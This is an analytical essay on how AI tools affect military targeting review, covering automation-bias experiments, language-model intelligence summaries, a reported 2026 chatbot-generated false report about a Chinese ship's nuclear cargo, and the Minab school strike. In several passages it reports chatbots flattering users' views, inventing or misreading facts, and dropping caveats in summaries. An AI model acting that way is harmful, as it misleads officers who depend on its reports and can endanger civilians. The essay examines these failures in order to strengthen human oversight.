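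Even trained radiologists can defer to wrong suggestions about images they can see for themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A mammogram is much harder to read than an image of a man with a camera, but most of what analysts look at, such as a blurred vehicle or a fence line, is probably closer in difficulty to the mammogram.

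Shereshevsky, however, reports no sign of automation bias in the largest study of serving personnel. He, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting tool and tested it on 2,015 members of the Israeli military, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially where many civilians might die. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming automation bias without evidence, and he is right that they assumed more than the data showed. He also warns that this is one study with clear limits.

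The comparison measures willingness to approve targets, but review depends on refusing the right ones. Officers who distrusted the tool and rejected one in ten of its proposals at random would show algorithm aversion, but they would catch only about one error in ten. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between the human and the machine source. This improves review if the detail helps officers find mistakes, but not if it only makes them feel better about the proposal. The study's abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical studies, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong advice.

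### Advice in fluent prose

A language model gives reasons for its output and can produce more when the user objects, whereas a box drawn on a picture or a rating beside a mammogram gives the user little to dispute.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much feedback matters over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three of four experiments the adviser was always a language model, instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the version with feedback, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they went along with the model that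 was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback they could not tell the two apart. The model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the model that was always right 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues do not treat as a real difference.

In another of the experiments, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Conversation was also more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. The questions were hard (average accuracy in a pilot was only 47%), so most participants could not catch an error by themselves. The finding about feedback matters most for targeting, because staff who approve a target are closer to the participants who never learned the answers. They may wait weeks for an assessment, and it may show that a building fell but not who was in it.

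Motivation does not seem to be enough either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, with access to an AI assistant that sometimes erred. Faulty answers reduced accuracy whether or not participants were under time pressure or earned money for being right. A later study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), summarises this work and notes that the faulty answers also left people more confident. In that later study, people were less willing to decline to answer when unsure if AI advice was available, even though the advice was usually wrong and they were paid for accuracy.

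This may be the more worrying result for a targeting board, because the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt protects people only if those reading the file can still notice their own doubt.

Bad advice from a language model can mislead professionals even when they know what mistakes such models make. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. Half the physicians received answers with serious errors planted in them, and their diagnostic scores were significantly lower than the other half's.

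There is much less evidence from officers using a language model. Besides the Taiwan exercise, Wilcox and Metcalf report a game at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which a team of staff officers had access to Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The officers asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it for half an hour before noticing. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, since no comparison team received the same bad plan from a human officer.

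That comparison might have shown little difference. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After written advice to minimise total deaths, 48% changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so these changes don't show that the advice made the cadets' judgments worse. But commanders make similar judgments about excessive harm, and these 28 cadets followed the most recent advice both times.

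### Whether students can stand in for staff

Most of the people in these experiments were undergraduates, online volunteers or cadets. Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin found that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. Before that study, in 2023, Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the general public, arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to behave differently from civilians.

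These rates do not transfer to a validating board, so the 67.3% from an online memory game should not go into the formula as if it described one. I expect trained staff to do better on familiar material, as the cadets did. The radiologist results suggest how much experience might help, since the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many bad suggestions as the novices but still missed over half.

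The direction of an effect carries over better. If students cannot tell a reliable model from an unreliable one without feedback, higher rank probably would not supply the missing information. Existing surveys of senior officers cover a different question. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at two US war colleges what would make them trust AI, but not whether they could catch its mistakes.

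The experiments also leave out institutional pressure. None penalized participants for saying no or had a commander waiting for the list. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed those procedures would let errors through without being biased herself, so testing individual psychology would not reveal the cause.

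### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers learn to spot bad target folders partly by building folders and by seeing bad ones. A good tool reduces both kinds of practice. In the invented batch of 1,000 targets, each of the twenty reviewers sees fifty a shift, so at an error rate of 1% she sees a wrong one every two shifts on average. If the tool improves and the error rate falls to 0.1%, she sees one every twenty shifts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. When e falls, d can therefore fall too, even if nobody raises the number of targets.

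Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry that soldiers who seldom make hard ethical decisions may become worse at making them, which philosophers call moral deskilling. The argument is plausible, but their own experiment gives it little support, because cadets who ignore the labels are still practising. None of the experiments described here followed military staff long enough to measure a loss of skill. Tossell and colleagues worked with their cadets for three months but measured influence, not ability.

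In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, says that people who use AI more use their brains differently and must stay able to criticise its output. The article finds little evidence that the Pentagon monitors such effects on its users. A former senior official who helped deploy AI in combat settings suggests that, given the urgency, this monitoring may not have been set up. He adds that about two weeks into any war, the prepared target list runs down and commanders start demanding new targets, which is when the ability to criticise AI output would matter most.

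### People make mistakes too

Defenders of these tools reasonably reply that unaided reviewers also err and tire. Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28% to 35% of trials before the robot offered an opinion. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In medicine, too, people can fail to benefit from a good tool. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 performed well alone, but giving doctors access to it did not improve their reasoning by a statistically significant amount.

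The formula can express this reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unaided staff misclassify 5% of targets and a second reader catches 60% of those errors. Two wrong targets in every hundred get through. If a tool misclassifies 1% of targets and its reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 0.8 wrong targets in every hundred get through. In this example, the poorly supervised tool is safer for civilians than the more carefully checked staff, and a commander would be wrong to refuse it on principle.

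The advantage disappears once the force strikes two and a half times as many targets, and the Scarlet Dragon exercises suggest that armies want much larger gains in speed from these tools. A tired analyst misses one clinic on one night, but a stale database or a model that tends to drop details can cause the same omission in every headquarters that uses it. The people who review machine output also get tired, because they work the same 12-hour shifts.

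If reviewers catch almost none of the tool's errors, their signatures add almost no protection for the people near the target, whose safety then depends on the tool's own error rate. A force could defend that arrangement if it had measured the error rate on the kind of targets it was striking. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published an error rate for the language tools in Maven.

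## Collecting, translating and summarising intelligence

Target development starts with more raw material than analysts can read. Intercepted calls, imagery reports, captured documents and social media posts arrive in several languages, and analysts have to reduce them to a few paragraphs for targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, most of whom will never read the originals. Intelligence agencies began using language models for part of this work early. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of making things up.

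### Four documents about one depot

Suppose the analyst working on the fuel depot has four documents. A site survey from two years ago lists seven warehouses in military use. Last week's imagery report describes tankers in the yard and "possibly an ambulance" beside the northern building. In an intercepted call, a man says in dialect, "The old man is sick, bring him in by the north gate tonight." An aid group's web page gives the opening hours of a clinic. The analyst asks the model to summarise fuel activity at the compound.

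The model first runs a search, which may rank the clinic's page below dozens of reports about trucks because the page never mentions fuel. The page would then never reach the model. Follow-up questions may not help, because chatbots tend to agree with the person asking. Defense One (2026) describes a February paper from Princeton that found this tendency gives users false confidence and keeps them within their original views.

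The next step is translation. Suppose local drivers call a worn-out tanker "the old man", and a caller says the old man is in bad shape and should be brought in by the north gate. The caller could mean a truck with a bad engine or somebody's father on his way to a doctor. An unsure linguist might put both readings in a note. A model will often return only one, and if it has just processed forty reports about tankers, it may choose "The old truck has broken down, bring it in by the north gate." That translation is clear and grammatical, but it omits the call's only hint that patients use that gate.

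Next, the model extracts facts into database fields. The imagery analyst wrote "possibly", but the database has no field for uncertainty, so the model either records an ambulance as certain or leaves it out. Dates can also go wrong. If a clerk corrected the survey's coordinates last month, the record may carry last month's date even though nobody has looked at the buildings for two years. The outdated data behind the Minab strike came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a CNN report relayed by Air Force Times. An analyst had written a note about the school, but it never reached the targeting database.

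Last, the model summarises the reports. If five reports describe military use of a site and one describes a clinic there, a summary that follows the majority will leave out the clinic. But if four of the five only repeat the fifth, an old survey, there are just two independent sources, and the clinic report is the newer one. To see this, readers need each report's provenance, meaning where it came from, how old it is and who or what produced it.

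Small losses add up over four steps. If each step preserves a given caveat nine times in ten (an invented figure), the probability that it survives all four is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about a third of the caveats never reach the commander. Human staffs also drop caveats when they pass reports along, and they leave a great deal of material unread. A rough machine translation of a call that no linguist would have had time to translate is still useful if the reader treats it as a reason to find a linguist.

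### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode.

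An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's manifest. According to CNN, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence" and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into "a standard intelligence report" and sent it up the chain of command.

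The military started preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to a CNN passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked further into the report just before the planned operation and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. One source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

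All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one outlet, and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment. The remark about a war is one person's opinion. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

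It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry in the manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the mistake a hallucination, but a misreading would fit the published facts equally well. The manifest might, for instance, have listed vacuum pumps, which have both ordinary industrial uses and nuclear ones. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest could have caught an invented entry, but catching a misreading would have required some knowledge of uranium enrichment.

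Either way, nobody seems to have checked effectively until the operation was nearly under way. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises their account that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

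### Why the formatting mattered

The analyst's second use of AI, putting the finding into a standard layout, may have done as much damage as the first, even though it added no new claim about the cargo. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and The Maritime Executive likewise describes a report "formatted like any other" that commanders treated as accurate.

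A language model can make a guess look like a finished intelligence report, because it can fill every heading with suitable prose whether or not anyone has done the work behind it. Writing a formal report by hand takes longer, since the author has to describe the sources, give dates and choose words for how sure she is, and she will probably notice if she has nothing to put under one of those headings. A guess that a person sends informally is usually easy to recognise. It might arrive as two lines in a chat window, with a question mark and part of a manifest pasted underneath, and the officer who receives it knows to ask what it is based on.

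Suppose 20 out of 100 pieces of analysis are properly vetted and 80 are guesses. Suppose also that when people write up reports by hand, 95% of the vetted pieces and 5% of the guesses end up in the standard format. That makes 19 vetted reports and 4 guesses, so a reader who assumes that a report in the standard format is vetted is right 83% of the time. If everyone then uses a drafting tool, and 95% of the guesses end up in the standard format too, the reader sees 19 vetted reports and 76 guesses that look the same. The same assumption is now right only 20% of the time, which is no better than picking pieces at random.

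Officers can misjudge whether a report has been checked even if none of its facts change. Those who learned over years that a certain layout meant a colleague had checked the contents will keep assuming so until someone tells them otherwise. Commanders could have treated the ship report with more suspicion from the start if it had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo.

### A model trained on intercepted calls

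In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, revealed that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was training its own large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, and one put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had used it.

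The unit needed a model that could process spoken Arabic. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a lecture that existing models could process standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, but not the dialects people speak. OpenAI had also refused the unit direct access to its model. After October 2023, reservists with experience at large technology companies joined the work. The training data covered Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic, according to The Jerusalem Post. A model trained on millions of real conversations should interpret phrases like "the old man is sick" better than one trained on newspapers.

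Sources told +972 Magazine that the army wanted a tool that could answer questions about specific individuals. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the project as reservists. The company's co-chief executive, Ori Goshen, gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. An officer who gets the answer "yes" can't see how clear the recording was, whether the name belonged to the right man, or how long ago the call took place. Goshen warned that such models often give answers that make no sense.

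Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the models "guessing machines" whose errors are inherent. He objected that the unit had taken personal conversations from people who were not suspected of anything to build a tool that could help establish suspicion. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thought such a tool might detect threats that people miss, but also that it risked drawing false connections. The military did not answer the reporters' specific questions. Its spokesperson said only that professionals lead "a rigorous process" for any use of such tools, to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, and did not give an error rate or say who checks translations.

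Checking is a more immediate problem with the army's smaller language models, because they were already in use. They transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords, so commanders in the West Bank can read intercepts without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. This saves time, but it removes the one reader who could recognise a joke or a mistranslation. One source described a model that picks out Palestinians who use words suggesting "troublemaking", a category that is vague even to a fluent speaker.

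Several intelligence sources said they were less concerned about the tools' accuracy in the West Bank than about the number of arrests the tools make possible. A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, an extendable six-month term without charge or trial. The authorities do not disclose the evidence, so detainees cannot point out errors in the software's interpretation of their words.

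### What the public error rates cover

No error rates have been published for the military tools, so the nearest public figures are for commercial chatbots and news. Cimpanu (2025), in *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year*, reports tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The tests mostly measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods from bad sources, so they give little information about what chatbots omit when summarising good ones.

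One of the false claims resembles the ship case. In June 2025, social media users noticed from flight-tracking data that a Chinese cargo plane had stopped transmitting its position, and concluded that it had secretly flown military support to Iran. Several chatbots repeated the claim. NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* quotes Meta's chatbot as answering that flight data "suggests China has sent cargo planes to Iran". The gap in the data showed only that the plane had stopped transmitting.

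Newer models seem to be better at this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, found in August that chatbots did surprisingly well. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard found that other chatbots gave worse answers to a similar question in 2026: DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed, and Microsoft's Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets. These single examples don't show how often chatbots make such errors, but they show that a chatbot can cite a real article that contains the number it reports, even though the number is false.

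An agency could measure omissions directly by planting one report of a clinic among forty others, asking the model for a summary, and counting how often the clinic appears over many trials. If the model mentioned the clinic in all of 60 trials, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss, and testers would have to repeat them whenever the model changed.

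### Making a summary checkable

The most useful feature is a link from each sentence to its source passage, which lets a reader settle a doubt quickly. In *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a shortened version of CNN's story, The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst discovered that the ship report came from AI. CNN had written that the analyst put the report together and that officials discovered its origin. A reader who sees only the shortened version has no reason to suspect a mistake, but could correct it in seconds with CNN's original sentence.

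Links do not reveal omissions, so the analyst also has to search for evidence against the conclusion, in this case any sign of civilians at the compound. She should list what she found but left out. Each item needs both the date of the record and the date when someone last observed the site. A translation should appear beside the original words, with any other reading a linguist would consider. The summary should keep the source's own expression of doubt. If the model replaces "possibly" with "80% confidence", the reader can't tell whether the figure refers to the ambulance, the translation or nothing specific. In a formal report, the drafting tool should leave a heading blank when the analyst has supplied nothing for it, and mark which findings came from a model.

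Under those conditions, the summary of the depot might read: "A two-year-old survey lists seven warehouses, all in military use. Imagery from last week shows tankers and 'possibly an ambulance'. One call in dialect is about either a sick man or a broken-down truck. An aid group's website lists a clinic at this address." This is clumsier than the first version, but a targeting officer can tell from it which document to open first.

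## Deciding what a site or person is

The targeting officer who opens those documents has to decide what the northern building is now. It could be a warehouse, a clinic, or a clinic with fuel drums in the back room, and each answer leads to a different decision. Almost everyone after her will take her answer as given. If she decides it is a warehouse, weaponeers will calculate how to destroy a warehouse and pilots will fly to its coordinates, but neither is responsible for checking whether she was right.

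### How a place gets its label

US forces keep such answers in MIDB, a central database maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* describes thousands of entries, each with a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry up to date. The Decoder reports that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule.

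Suppose an analyst records the fuel depot for the first time. She gives the whole compound one number and a code for its function, fuel storage. She or a colleague then adds the parts, such as the pump house, the tanks and the seven warehouses, so that planners can place an aimpoint on any of them. The warehouses count as military because the compound does. When the northern warehouse becomes a clinic, the record doesn't change until someone notices the new fence, works out what it means and splits the entry into two.

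Files on people go out of date faster. Suppose analysts believe that a man who drives tankers from the depot is an enemy supply officer. Their file links a name, a face, a phone and a role, and any of those links may be wrong or out of date. He may have lent the phone to his brother, or he may be a civilian who drives for anyone with cash. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours, mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing, and fired a missile that killed ten civilians.

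Target validation is meant to catch such errors by checking whether the description is true now. A description can become false without anyone making a mistake. If 1% of sites change their use each year (an invented rate), nearly 10% will have changed after ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). On a list of 1,000 targets, about 96 entries that were correct when an analyst typed them in would then be wrong.

Some target data on Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date in the mid-2010s, according to a former senior intelligence official quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the system by hand. Starting in 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating data on several thousand old targets there with new satellite images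 and other intelligence.

In principle, several people have to confirm that an entry is still accurate. The New York Times reports that officers at Central Command must check information from the DIA or any other agency. It also reports that intelligence officers are expected to update old data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. With three organisations involved, each can assume that another has checked. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post only that the duty to update the entry for the school in Minab "probably" lay with either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA.

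### Why later checks miss a wrong label

The later safeguards mostly measure harm around the target. A collateral damage estimate counts the patients in a clinic next to a targeted warehouse. If the file misidentifies the clinic itself as a warehouse, the estimate does not count its patients as civilians, and the lawyer who weighs proportionality starts from a figure that is far too low. More accurate weapons do not correct this error, and they make a hit on the misidentified building more likely.

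Larry Lewis has studied civilian casualties for the US military and at CNA, a research organisation that advises it. He attributes about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In many of those misidentifications, troops or aircrew mistook someone's behaviour for a threat, so the figure is better evidence about misidentifying people than about misidentifying buildings.

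Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation of the air war against Islamic State also covers buildings. The Pentagon's assessments found misidentification in only 4% of civilian casualty cases. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries, so these incidents harmed more than twice as many people, on average, as other incidents. One would expect this if planners choose weapons to protect the neighbours but do not know that the people inside are civilians too.

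Khan's 17% comes from a selection of sites, so it is not a rate for the whole war. Still, the gap between 4% and 17% likely arises because officers who assess a strike from the same records that justified it tend to conclude that the target was what the records described.

### How a school in Minab stayed on the target list

The attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case, although the Pentagon has not released its findings. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg learned in mid-October that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the report until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

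Sources disagree even on the number of deaths and munitions. The Minab prosecutor counts 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. Bloomberg reports two Tomahawk missiles, Just Security describes three strikes on the school, and the Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit it.

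The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that workers had removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post dates the wall between them to 2015. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes Bloomberg's images, which show a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. The school also appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters (2026) found archived copies of its website.

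Manson's sources told Bloomberg that in 2019 at least one American analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence system. That system was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Manson reports that at least two systems for notes on imagery have never been connected to the database. According to an earlier New York Times report that Manson cites, the analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school.

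According to Manson, other analysts checked the same site repeatedly over the following years, and nobody corrected the database. Neglect alone therefore doesn't explain why the error lasted. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay by a former intelligence officer, offers a plausible reason. After hundreds of targets, it takes discipline to reassess an old one properly, and leaving an assessment unchanged is easier than challenging it. The essay labels its account of Minab as speculation.

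When the war began, the DIA still coded the building as military, and Central Command officers used that coding to create the coordinates, according to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry who spoke to The New York Times. The Iranian navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on missiles and on countries such as China. In March, people close to the strike disagreed about what the military thought it was hitting. One of The Washington Post's sources said the target list described the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

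Commanders had reason to doubt the whole list. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and that analysts could not update everything in time.

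A warning of this kind may be easy to ignore. If most of the Iranian records were old, most would have carried the same alert, so the alert would not have distinguished the school from a radar station unchanged since 2010. Heeding it might not have saved the school either, because the earlier re-checks had passed the site and another hurried look at the same images could have passed it again.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that it is unclear why. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes.

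This account does not fit easily with CNN's. If one system did warn that the records were old, users had some reason to expect a warning from Maven too. Perhaps the alerts did not carry over when the records moved into Maven, and its users took the absence of alerts as a good sign. Or perhaps the commanders who saw the alerts and the staff who trusted Maven were different people. Nothing published so far shows whether either explanation is correct.

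Bloomberg's sources said the first day's pace also left less time for further confirmation. The pace does not fully explain the failure, though. If a careful re-check of each file takes two hours, 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts could work through 1,000 files in a little over eight days. Planners had weeks, and by the Israeli military's account the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building their target lists. If these rough numbers are anywhere near right, planners had time for a full re-check, but it had to start before the final rush.

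The Pentagon had also cut staff whose job was to look for civilians. Bloomberg reported that the department's civilian-harm teams had shrunk by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody from any of these teams had looked at the school's file by the time the Navy launched its missiles. In a March article carried by TribLive, Central Command's spokesman, Capt. Tim Hawkins, had denied that only one person was assigned to this work but gave no other number. At two hours a file, ten people could check 60 targets a day and one person could check six. Even the full team could not have checked the opening day's list in a day, so its value depended on someone sending it the doubtful cases, and nobody who handled the Minab target seems to have doubted it.

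### Whether AI caused the error or could have caught it

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The people who compiled the list missed walls that were visible from space and a school that anyone could find with an internet search. Software can process far more material than a team of analysts, without the lapses in attention that come from boredom. Albergotti reports that reviewers usually recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send an anomaly to computer vision software that compares images pixel by pixel. But they would have requested that comparison only if something already looked wrong.

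The dates support part of this reading by showing that no AI tool created the false record. The wall went up, the analyst wrote the note and reviewers began overlooking it years before the Pentagon had a language model on a classified network.

Bloomberg's September report covers a later step, when the false record led to a strike. Officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on Maven. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. This may well be an accurate description of the contract. But it also confirms the problem the officials described, because if Palantir did not consider Maven responsible for finding bad intelligence, nobody was doing that job when users relied on Maven for it.

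The two readings are compatible. Outdated data explains why the school was on the list, and misplaced trust in Maven may explain why no one made a last check. How much that trust mattered depends on what staff would have done without the software. They might have checked more carefully, knowing that no one else would, or they might have relied on the same record and struck the same building on the third day. The Pentagon's investigators interviewed the people involved and could have asked them about this, which is one reason the inquiry's publication matters.

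Albergotti is almost certainly right that AI could have found the school, since a web search could have. But AI tools were in use at Central Command, and the school stayed on the list. The ability to find a school protects people only if someone has built it into the process and someone else acts on the result. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played and, if the data was out of date, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" (quoted in Air Force Times). The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

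### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens and wounding at least twenty people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which stood a few hundred yards away. No AI was involved, so the case suggests how much of the Minab failure can happen without it.

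The Chinese embassy in Belgrade had moved to its new building a year or so earlier, and China had told the State Department, but nobody had put the new address into the military's database. According to *27 Years Later*, whose author served as an intelligence officer in the bombing campaign, the briefing slide called the building "Belgrade Warehouse 1". Several agencies validated the target, and staff briefed it to President Clinton. Each approval looked like independent support, but they were all repeating the CIA's original mistake. Everything else on the slide was correct, and even the casualty estimate proved fairly accurate, except about who the casualties would be.

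In 1999, an intelligence officer also suspected that the location was wrong and telephoned colleagues about it in the days before the strike, according to the explanation US officials later gave Beijing. The target stayed on the list. As with the remark about the school, people who could have passed the doubt on heard it, but no one who heard it stopped the attack.

*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* also reports that General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, wanted 2,000 targets, and that staff called the scramble to find them "T2K". Afterwards the CIA's director, George Tenet, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

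The original error in Belgrade was that CIA officers attached a correct description to the wrong building. In Minab, the building was mapped correctly, but its description was out of date. A tool that flags old records would not have caught the Belgrade error, because the target was a new nomination. A tool that looks up what stands at a set of coordinates might have caught both errors, if its sources included the embassy's new address.

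The Belgrade case therefore counts against blaming AI for the kind of mistake made in Minab, but it is weaker evidence on how often such mistakes will happen. Clark's staff were looking for 2,000 targets over an eleven-week campaign. In Iran, US forces struck half that number in a day. If even a small share of old records are wrong, a force that can use them all at once will make its mistakes before anyone has learned from the first.

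### What a model can gather for the officer

A language model with search tools could do much of the reading that nobody did for Minab. Given an entry's coordinates, it could look up what maps, business directories and local websites list there, including pages in Persian. It could also search analysts' old remarks for the site's names and numbers, and compare the record's date with the date someone last observed the place. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic cross-check against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence.

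But a model can only read data that someone has connected to it. The 2019 remark was in a separate system, so an assistant that searched only the official database would have correctly reported that the database did not mention a school. Manson describes an unpublished Pentagon targeting document, revised in April 2026, that calls for standardised target intelligence across the whole system instead of reliance on local databases, but says no single solution exists yet. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told The Washington Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

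Suppose that the connections exist and, using invented rates, that ten of the 1,000 targets on a list are really civilian. A model finds evidence of civilian use for eight of those ten, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 valid targets, about 50. Analysts now have 58 files to examine closely. At two hours each, twenty people need about half a day, instead of eight days for all 1,000, and they have a good chance of removing eight places like the school in Minab.

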